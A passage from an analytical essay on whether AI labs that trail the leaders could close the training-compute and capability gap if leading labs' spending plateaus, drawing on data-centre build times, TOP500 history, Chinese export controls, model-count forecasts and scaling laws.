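Suppose that a leader's purchases, measured in computing power, tripled every year before the plateau, and that it retires 20% of its stock each year. If it bought 100 units in the last year of growth, it bought 33 the year before and 11 the year before that. After retirements, its stock is about 136 units when the plateau begins. In the first year of the plateau it keeps 109 of these and buys 149 new ones, so the stock grows to 258 units, or 1.89 times its previous size. Over the next three years the stock grows by factors of 1.66, 1.57 and 1.53, approaching the hardware rate of 1.49. After four years it is 7.6 times as large as at the start, compared with 4.9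 times if it had grown only at the hardware rate.

Tripling is a reasonable middle value. Epoch AI estimates that the compute installed worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024, while OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year. The retirement rate is a guess, but it matters less in the first year, when the stock grows to 1.94 times its size if 10% is retired and 1.89 times if 20% is.

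A follower whose spending keeps growing at the same rate gets no such bonus, because its stock already grows exactly as fast as its purchases. Measured in installed chips, a tenfold gap therefore takes longer to close. If the follower doubles its spending every year, parity takes 3.9 years instead of 3.3. If spending grows 1.5 times a year, it takes 6.8 years instead of 5.7, and at 1.25 times a year, 12.4 years instead of 10.3. A follower that levels off at the same time as the leader, after tripling its purchases, does get the bonus and reaches the leader's old stock in 4.7 years rather than 5.8.

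But the correction applies only to companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta. Renters such as OpenAI and Anthropic have to pay for the same chips again every year, so the uncorrected formula fits them better.

### Construction time

A bigger budget adds no compute until there is a building with enough power for the chips. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. When Epoch AI introduced its database of large data centres, build times for individual sites ranged from one year, which was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years.

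These figures leave out the time spent finding land and arranging finance, because Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction. It stops when the site's power capacity reaches one gigawatt. The sites are all in the United States, so a follower elsewhere could be faster or slower.

The delay to add to the formula depends on when the follower starts building. A follower that has been doubling its compute every year already has next year's data centres under construction, so it adds no delay. A follower that starts expanding only after the leader's spending has flattened waits about two years for its first gigawatt site. If its budget was flat until then, the gap stays at tenfold during the wait, and parity takes 5.3 years instead of 3.3.

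The leader also has projects under way. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the present capacity of Colossus 2. Even if Meta started no new sites from now on, its compute could rise sharply for another year. This lag would delay the slowdown in the leader's compute but give followers some warning, because the leader would stop breaking ground on new sites well before it stopped adding capacity.

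Bigger projects generally take longer. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI estimated almost no delay for renting up to $30 million of compute and about half a year for buying up to $1 billion of chips. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one, costing $10 billion to $30 billion, takes two to three. An investment of $300 billion would probably require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the lead time, though Epoch AI thought the figure could be as low as four months.

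A follower can overlap these waits by starting each project before the previous one has paid off, though its lenders may not allow that. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step, because a failed thousandfold jump would be ruinous. But a follower doesn't have to expand the whole chip industry as the leaders did. If the leaders' orders have levelled off, the factories that supplied their growth already exist, and one follower's extra orders are small by comparison. Several followers growing at once could still face shortages.

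Followers can add compute fastest by taking over someone else's data centre instead of building their own. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects that the price included a large premium. A plateau might make such deals cheaper if it left some owners with spare capacity, but if every site was full, followers would have to build.

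### What happened when supercomputers slowed down

Growth in supercomputer performance slowed in the 2010s, which allows a rough test of whether followers catch up when leaders slow down. The TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest known machines twice a year since June 1993. It scores them by how many 64-bit arithmetic operations they perform per second while solving a large set of equations. One teraflop/s is a trillion operations per second, and one petaflop/s is a thousand times as many.

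Growth slowed first at the bottom of the list. eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer* reported that the score of the last-placed machine rose 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and only about 55% a year afterwards. The Register (2014) explained that the list as a whole kept up its pace for longer because a few enormous new machines made up for slower growth below them. *Green HPC* (2024) dates the slowdown in overall growth to the second half of 2013. From June 2014 to November 2026, last place improved by about 28% a year and first place by about 40%.

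If slower growth had let followers catch up, the ratio between first and last place would have shrunk. The lag in the table is the time since a first-placed machine first reached last place's current score.

| List | First place (teraflop/s) | Last place (teraflop/s) | Ratio | Lag of last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.0597 | 0.000422 | 141 | Unknown |
| June 2008 | 1,026 | About 9.6 | About 107 | 6 years |
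| June 2014 | 33,860 | 133.7 | 253 | 9 years |
| November 2015 | 33,860 | 204.3 | 166 | 10 years |
| June 2019 | 148,600 | 1,022 | 145 | 11 years |
| November 2026 | 2,198,400 | 2,857 | 769 | 15 years |

The 1993 scores come from a 2018 TOP500 slide deck, and TOP500's history of past winners helps to date the lags. The later last-place scores come from Vice, eWeek's *Supercomputing Trends*, Saylor Academy and ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The last-place score for 2008 is calculated backward from the 2014 score, assuming growth of 55% a year.

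The last-placed machine has fallen further behind the first. It was about 107 times slower in 2008 and is 769 times slower now, and its lag has grown from six years to 15. Most of the increase in the speed ratio came after 2019, when governments began to install machines capable of more than a thousand petaflop/s.

This doesn't contradict the formula, which gives a catch-up date only when the follower grows faster. Last place did grow faster than first for a short time. China's Tianhe-2 held first place from June 2013 until June 2016 with an unchanged score. Between June 2014 and November 2015, the last-place score rose by half, and the ratio of first to last fell from 253 to 166. The gap widened again when another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, nearly tripled the top score.

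The top of the list has stopped changing again. The November 2026 list has the same ten leaders as the June one and only 27 new machines, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). The ratio of the top score to the last-place score fell from 826 to 769 in those five months. But the last-place score has risen by only about 13% a year since June 2024, when it was 2.13 petaflop/s, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). At that pace it would take about 55 years to reach the present top score, even if nobody built a faster machine.

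The same factors slowed both the leaders and the followers. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, attributed the slowdown to slower progress in chips and the cost and limited supply of electricity, and found that the average machine stayed on the list three times as long as in 2008. The Next Platform noted that the slowdown persisted long after the economy recovered from the recession that began in 2007, which some observers had blamed. Slower progress in chips should affect both ends of the list about equally, just as the hardware rate cancels out in the formula. The gap probably widened because owners near the bottom kept old machines for longer, while a few governments continued to pay for bigger ones.

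The result is more favourable for tenth place. In June 2014 the first machine was 10.8 times as fast as the tenth. In November 2026 it is 5.1 times as fast, so the richest followers have halved their gap. But their lag has doubled from three years to six, because the top speed now rises so slowly that it took six years to grow by a factor of five. A plateau in AI spending would lengthen measured lags in the same way.

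AI followers have more in common with the owners of the top ten machines than with the owner of the 500th, who is usually not trying to reach first place. A government that does try can get there in one step. China's LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place, with a score 22% above that of the previous leader, the American machine El Capitan. But TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) also reports results for a test that mixes in lower-precision arithmetic, which AI training uses heavily, and there LineShine came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's speed.

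## Judging who keeps spending and how many reach frontier scale

All of these catch-up dates depend on followers continuing to raise their budgets after the leaders stop. Whether they do depends partly on why the leaders stopped, because a cause that affects everyone leaves the gap unchanged. It also depends on whether followers can get chips, which for large Chinese companies is now a bigger obstacle than money.

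### What stops the leaders may stop the followers too

The entries in this table are judgements, since no plateau has happened yet.

| Cause of the plateau | Could followers keep expanding? | Would they want to? | Chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw | Only with their own cash or state money | Some would | Fall |
| Returns from AI disappoint | Yes, if they have the cash | Mainly states | Fall |
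| Chips run short | Hardly | Yes | Rise |
| Power or building sites run short in the US | Yes, in other countries | Yes | Probably fall |
| Leaders agree to slow down | Yes, unless export rules stop them | Yes | Fall only if leaders buy fewer chips |

If investors withdrew, start-ups would suffer at least as much as the leaders. JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, 环球网 reported. The bank also thinks the industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from companies' own cash flow. Start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable cash flow. Much of the money raised in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028, so a loss of confidence would take about a year to reduce the amount of new compute.

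Disappointing returns would discourage most private followers, because they sell much the same product as the leaders. A government that wants AI for defence, or to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, has other reasons to continue. It could also buy chips cheaply, since chipmakers would have spare capacity and some owners would want to sell.

A chip shortage is the worst case for followers. The leaders already have long-term contracts for much of the supply, and everyone else would bid for the rest. An electricity shortage in the United States would help followers, because the chip factories that had been supplying the leaders would need other customers.

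Whether an agreement among the leaders lowered chip prices would depend on what it limited. If it limited only the size of training runs, the leaders would still buy chips to serve users, and they could resume training later with a larger stock. If it limited purchases, chips would become cheaper, but governments that supported the agreement would have a strong reason to keep those chips from anyone who hadn't signed.

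The banks that forecast a plateau in 2028 mostly give financial reasons, so the first two causes deserve the most weight. In both, chips become cheaper, but only some followers are able or willing to buy them.

### Chinese companies have money but not enough chips

Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan (between $11 billion and $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 郑's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. These figures make Tencent look closer to Anthropic than it is, because Tencent's also covers land, offices and intellectual property, as Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026) notes, and because Anthropic mostly pays rent instead of buying equipment that lasts for years. Still, Tencent can clearly afford more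 than a tenth of what Anthropic spends, so the tenfold ratio based on Chinese start-ups doesn't apply to it.

But Tencent doesn't plan to keep raising its budget. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that cash payments would stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably fall. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company could use the finished infrastructure in 2028, and expected any equipment it still needed to be much cheaper by then. AI spending has already pushed Tencent's free cash flow below zero, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*. Tencent's spending would therefore level off at about the same time as that of the American leaders, so it would never reach parity with them.

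Alibaba may cut its 2032 target of 20 gigawatts for a different reason. China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026) reported that the company announced the target only in September. Two months later, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the target might be cut because of changes in governments' policies on computing power, and that capital spending might fall somewhat too, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. But Wu also expected 2027 and the first half of 2028 to be Alibaba's biggest period of sustained investment, as its chip-design unit T-Head increases production.

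Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reported that Alibaba expects most of its new AI compute after 2027 to come from its chip subsidiary, T-Head. Alibaba expects cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% next year, then return to at least 50% in 2028. Analysts at Citi called this a pragmatic response to export limits and saw no change in Alibaba's long-term ambitions, according to CFi.CN's *花旗下调阿里巴巴目标价 此前公司预计明年云服务营收增速将有所放缓* (2026). Alibaba's doubts about its target are therefore good evidence that export controls work but weak evidence that the company wants to spend less.

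American policy changed most. In November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Data centres with advanced American chips now need a licence if they provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need one, with an exception for American buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

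Lau said the restrictions leave every Chinese developer with less advanced compute, whether it rents or builds abroad, so Tencent's next model may take longer. He was less worried about inference, because Chinese chips can already run Tencent's efficient models. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Developers can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reported that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them.

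Wu says that Chinese computing power is developing "faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), but it is starting from a low base. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google's AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 25 times as much as Huawei has installed at its Horinger site. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei also hopes to raise performance by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch AI does not expect the first AI chip made this way until 2030.

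A change in American policy could increase Chinese compute much faster. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if the United States allowed the export of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips would equal about 37 Horingers. A plateau might make such exports more likely, because Nvidia would need new customers and have more reason to lobby for looser rules.

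Through its East Data, West Compute programme, the Chinese state also aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 quintillion 32-bit operations per second in 2025, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). But in 2023 China's capacity was spread over 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, among other sites, so a national total is a poor guide to the largest model that any one developer could train.

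In April, Epoch AI doubted that the compute gap between the United States and China would narrow much within two or three years, and was much less certain about what would happen later. The new rule, issued since then, makes a quick catch-up even less likely. If the plateau comes in 2028, Chinese followers will probably enter it with enough money to expand but without enough good chips.

### Elsewhere, much of the new compute goes to the leaders

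Several American followers are already close to the lead. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Meta's AI lab about 1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The compute of these two developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) differs by less than a factor of three.

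Meta is still building at the leaders' pace, but SpaceXAI now rents capacity to Google as well as Anthropic. A follower that does this earns a steady income from its chips, although the compute goes to its competitors.

Gulf money has often gone into projects that serve American AI developers. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, with OpenAI as a main user of its first gigawatt. In November 2025 the Saudi state company Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. Both countries are wealthy enough to keep spending through a credit squeeze, and Saudi Aramco has trained a large model itself. But Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restores licence requirements for a group of countries that includes both, so Washington can influence who uses their chips. Japan's most prominent AI investor, SoftBank, has also put much of its money into OpenAI,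 while a large part of the Japanese government's AI and semiconductor budget supports chip manufacturing.

Other governments want to build computing capacity for their own companies and researchers. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and India offered subsidised access to a pool of about 38,000 processors. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, divided among the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver.

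Many of these plans would be big enough for a very large training run, though they look small beside Colossus 2, the largest known data centre. Epoch AI's counting study uses a peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, of which real runs achieve 20% to 60%. At 40% of peak speed, 29,000 H100s can carry out 10^26 operations in 100 days. The next table applies this rate to some of the candidates, counting a new Nvidia chip as 2.5 H100s and assuming that one developer gets the whole site.

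| Site or programme | Status | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Installed | 1,500,000 | 5×10^27 |
| Horinger, China | Installed | 81,000 | 3×10^26 |
| Horinger, China, early 2028 | Projected | 141,000 | 5×10^26 |
| First 200 megawatts of the UAE campus | Announced in 2025 | About 180,000 | 6×10^26 |
| One EU gigafactory | Announced in 2025 | About 250,000 | 9×10^26 |
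| Typical South Korean buyer | Announced in 2025 | About 125,000 | 4×10^26 |
| India's subsidised pool | Offered in 2025 | At most 38,000 | 1×10^26 |

Every row is above a tenth of Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, so each site or pool could in principle support a run at today's publicly known frontier scale. Horinger's real limit may be lower because of its software, and India's may be lower because its chips are of several types and spread across several places.

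However, hardly anyone would devote a shared site to one training run for 100 days. A European gigafactory that divided a year's compute equally among 100 users would give each about 3×10^25 FLOP, about 4% of what one user could get from the whole site in 100 days. South Korean manufacturers want chips for factories, cars and robots as well as for language models. Judging whether a programme will create a new developer at frontier scale requires knowing how much compute its largest user will get.

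### Two forecasts of how many models will get there

Two studies from spring 2025 forecast how many models would exceed fixed amounts of training compute, and also counted models close to the largest training run in compute. Both used Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, which includes models for reasons such as high training cost, wide use or record results.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calculates the compute of each year's largest training run from the cost of its cluster, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then draws that year's models from the historical distribution of model sizes, adjusted to fit an assumed number of models above a tenth of the largest run's compute. The study counts only separate training runs, so several versions built on one base model count once.

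Three of the six inputs differ between its scenarios:

| | Investment levels off | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the plateau scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP falls from 235 to 61, with only three a year near the frontier. The figure of three is an assumption, based on the historical median since 2010 and the expectation that only one or two developers would keep investing at the top level. The scenario also assumes that the whole field releases far fewer models. Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis found that its counts depend more on the number of models released and on how compute is divided among them than on investment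 in the largest run. The drop in models above 10^26 FLOP therefore mostly shows what happens if AI development as a whole disappoints, and doesn't isolate the effect of the leaders' spending levelling off while others continue.

The leaders have also exceeded the low scenario. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about $35 billion, including buildings. A plateau beginning in 2028 would start from a higher level of spending than the study assumed.

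Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started instead with all the compute used for AI, which they assumed would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% afterwards. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. They projected 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

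Their count near the frontier barely changes, at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals run from about 6 to 35. A simplified version of the calculation explains why. Suppose that runs within a factor of ten of the largest are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Their average size is then 39% of the largest run. If L is the largest run's share of all training compute, their number is about:

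0.9 / (0.39 × L)

Kumar and Manning drew L, the largest run's share of compute, mostly from a range of 5% to 50%. The formula gives 46 models at 5%, 14 or 15 at the middle value of about 16%, and five at 50%. The growth of compute cancels out of the formula, so the count stays steady because they assumed the same range for L every year. A plateau would change the count only if it changed L.

The model reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning considered this strong evidence, but they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so it wasn't a test on new data. The actual counts were between 7 and 19 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, well above the three that Epoch AI assumed in its low scenario. The two definitions of the frontier may differ slightly, but three would be unusually few for this decade.

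### What the counts show so far

The early count of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is near the bottom of both forecasts. An Epoch AI survey that runs to about the middle of 2025 listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude was speculative. Grok 4 raises the known total to three. Kumar and Manning had forecast seven by the end of 2025, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch AI had forecast about ten.

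The true number could be higher, because the developers of several models on Epoch AI's list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had published too little for Epoch AI to give a figure. The forecasts for the end of 2026 are much higher and will be even harder to check. Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models, and Epoch AI forecasts around 30.

The count is low partly because developers put less compute into single runs than past trends implied. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's Josh You told the site that using about half of OpenAI's chips this way would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for users and experiments. OpenAI instead spent more on reasoning training, and GPT-5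 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

Kumar and Manning's 40% share for training released models was probably too high as well. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If research compute was split similarly in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute that year.

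The chip shortage that held back the biggest runs has since eased. By the end of 2025, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied less than 2% of OpenAI's compute for 100 days. You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5. If the guess is right, frontier scale now begins at about 1.3×10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 is no longer the largest run.

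There are far fewer developers than models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers: seven American companies, three Chinese ones (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), France's Mistral and Saudi Aramco. One of the 12, Inflection, stopped competing in 2024 when most of its staff moved to Microsoft. Kumar and Manning's 15 models a year near the frontier might therefore come from only five to ten developers.

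### Whether a plateau would bring in more developers

Catch-up arithmetic suggests that a plateau would let more developers reach frontier scale, while Epoch AI's scenario suggests that fewer would. They conflict partly because they use different measures. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises in every scenario, because better chips keep lowering the cost of a run that size. At about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, the cluster for a 100-day run costs around $640 million today. If hardware keeps improving at the same rate, it would cost less than $90 million in five years.

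Once the leader stops raising its budget, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run could rise or fall, depending heavily on how much the followers spend. As an illustration, suppose the largest run takes 30% of all training compute when the leader's budget levels off. If everyone else doubles their spending each year, the largest run's share falls to 18% after one year and 10% after two, and the formula's count rises from 8 models to 13 and then 24. If everyone else instead halves their spending in the first year, the share rises to 46% and the count falls to 5.

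The best-known argument that the number of frontier AI companies will shrink comes from chipmaking. In the early 2000s about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips. By the end of the 2010s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left, because each new generation of factories cost more than the last. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, largely because of the cost. Ownership of AI compute is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American cloud companies held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

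But chipmakers dropped out while the cost of staying at the frontier kept rising. AI developers face the same problem now, before any plateau. If the cost of the largest training run grew by a factor of 3.5 each year from Grok 4's $500 million, it would reach about $21 billion by mid-2028, and a run a tenth as large would cost $2.1 billion. If the largest budgets then stayed flat, the cost of the smaller run would stop rising too. That cost would be less than Tencent spent in an average month of the third quarter of 2026, though a developer also has to pay for the experiments behind the run. AI developers can also rent compute, while a company that wants to make leading-edge chips has to build a factory and spend years learning to run it.

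The comparison with chipmaking fits better if entry stays too expensive for any developer whose AI business isn't making money. Weaker developers would then merge, leave the market or rent out their chips, as SpaceXAI has begun to do. State support can keep a few competitors going, as it has for China's SMIC and Japan's Rapidus, which is trying to start making leading-edge chips.

A plateau would allow more developers to reach frontier scale if it came from American power shortages or from an agreement that still allowed chip sales, and if followers had money that didn't depend on quick profits from AI. Fewer would reach it if companies could no longer borrow, if returns disappointed everyone or if chips stayed scarce. Strict export controls could also keep Chinese companies from reaching that scale even when chips were plentiful elsewhere.

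On current forecasts, the most likely plateau is a financial one in 2028, with export controls restricting Chinese buyers. Tencent plans to cut back at about that time, and Alibaba will depend mainly on its own chips. The number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would then probably stay near Kumar and Manning's figure of 15 a year for the first two or three years. It could fall towards five if followers cut back, or exceed 20 if states and cash-rich companies bought the chips that the leaders no longer wanted.

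## Turning a compute gap into a capability gap

A developer at frontier scale may still have only a tenth of the leader's compute. How much worse its models are depends on how much models improve with more training compute, and on the units used to measure capability. If the compute gap stays tenfold, the capability gap shrinks towards zero over time in some units and keeps growing in others.

### The access effect and the performance effect

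Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the link between money and performance with one formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is what a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance p. Better chips improve f_h. Better training methods and data improve f_a, which means algorithmic efficiency rises.

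Any such improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model.

Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer's budget stays constant and that everyone gets the same chips and methods. They imagine a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes some level. The biggest spender reaches it first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually even an individual can afford it. By then the performance effect has taken the biggest spender well past Capability X. Under these assumptions, more money always buys more performance, so shared progress never changes who is ahead.

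The paper later drops its assumption that budgets stay constant, because the leaders were raising theirs and widening the gap. A spending plateau would make the assumption true for the leaders, and the gap would narrow if followers kept raising their budgets.

How fast this happens depends on how quickly algorithms become more efficient. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a rate of 2.8 times a year, an estimate that predates reasoning models. Combined with hardware improvement of 1.49 times a year, this means that effective compute on a flat budget grows about 4.2 times a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then match the leader's starting performance after 1.6 years, even if the follower's budget never rose. It would take 5.8 years to match the leader's starting compute in raw operations.

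If both budgets stayed flat, the follower would remain 1.6 years behind. At present, effective compute at the frontier grows nearly 15-fold a year, so a tenfold compute gap puts the follower only about ten months behind. The measured lag is even shorter, at around six months, probably because followers also copy and distil.

Methods can matter more than the size of a training run. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. His statement also makes the forum guess of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 look less likely.

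### What a tenfold gap is worth in loss

Gundlach and colleagues argue that "meek" models, trained on small fixed budgets, will end up nearly as good as the best ones. Their argument is about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, so higher probabilities mean lower loss. Pachocki (2026) points out in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that predicting data well is equivalent to compressing it well.

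The paper uses this law, where C is training compute in FLOP:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the rest of the loss by 30%. The loss is 1.800 at 10^26 FLOP and 1.770 at 10^27, so ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.030. Going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP lowers it by only 0.021.

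These differences are small. A gap of 0.030 means that the larger model typically gives the correct token a probability about 3% higher, for example 51.5% instead of 50%. The paper also has a formula for how much text an ideal observer would have to read to be 95% confident which of two models predicts better. The formula gives about 88 tokens for a gap of 0.030 and 126 for a gap of 0.021.

The paper's main simulation compares a developer that always spends $1,000 with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks. After ten years, the second developer's budget is more than 300,000 times as large as the first's, but the gap is down to about 0.09.

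According to an appendix to the paper, the gap would change little if growth in investment slowed or stopped after five years. With the paper's numbers, stopping growth completely would leave a gap of about 0.06 after ten years instead of 0.09. A plateau has little effect in this model only because loss responds so weakly to compute. That doesn't settle whether a difference of 0.03 is important.

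The paper's own evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best models at any price, using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The cheap models were catching up quickly, but this comparison shows what users can afford to run, not what developers can afford to train. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. It was largest in 2023 and 2024, while their theory put the peak for models with 7 billion parameters at around 2027. They call these data inconclusive, which seems right, since developers publish parameter counts only for open models and many small models learn from larger ones.

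Newer data show that a leader's loss can also drop suddenly. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a private sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. If so, the sudden drop is compatible with diminishing returns, but the gap in loss between a leader and a follower could still widen within months.

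### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

The same three researchers and two MIT colleagues later showed that this argument has a limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap eventually vanishes on every bounded measure, meaning one with a maximum value. Even if the leader's compute grows much faster than the follower's, their results approach the same maximum, which leaves the leader less room to stay ahead.

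Scores on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, have already levelled off near their ceiling. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

On unbounded measures the gap can persist or grow. Fogelson and colleagues give an exact condition. If P(C) is the performance that a model reaches with effective compute C, the gap vanishes only if

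P(C) / log log C → 0 as C grows

For the capability gap to close, performance must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires P to behave smoothly enough at large C.) If the leader's compute grows like b^t and the follower's like a^t, with b larger than a, their logarithms grow like t log b and t log a, so the difference between them keeps rising. Taking the logarithm again makes the difference constant, at log(log b / log a), so if performance grows like log log C, the gap doesn't close.

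Hardly any useful unbounded measure grows that slowly. Going from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP would raise log log C by only 0.7.

The paper illustrates the difference with two software engineers who use AI coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in each stretch. She judges models by their success rate on tasks of a fixed length, which can't exceed 100%, so she gradually stops noticing the difference between the best model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with an acceptable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps benefiting from bigger models.

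Both engineers could be using the same two models. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and failing any one of them ruins it. An agent that fails on 2% of steps has about a 50% chance of finishing a 34-step task. An agent that fails on 1% of steps has the same chance of finishing a 69-step task. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore lets the better agent do tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success.

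Reliability works in a similar way. Engineers often count it in nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines can keep rising even though the success rate can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, near the top of a benchmark, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a tenfold compute gap amounts to about 0.15 of a nine. The gap in nines stays the same as long as the compute gap stays tenfold, even as the difference in success rates becomes too small to see.

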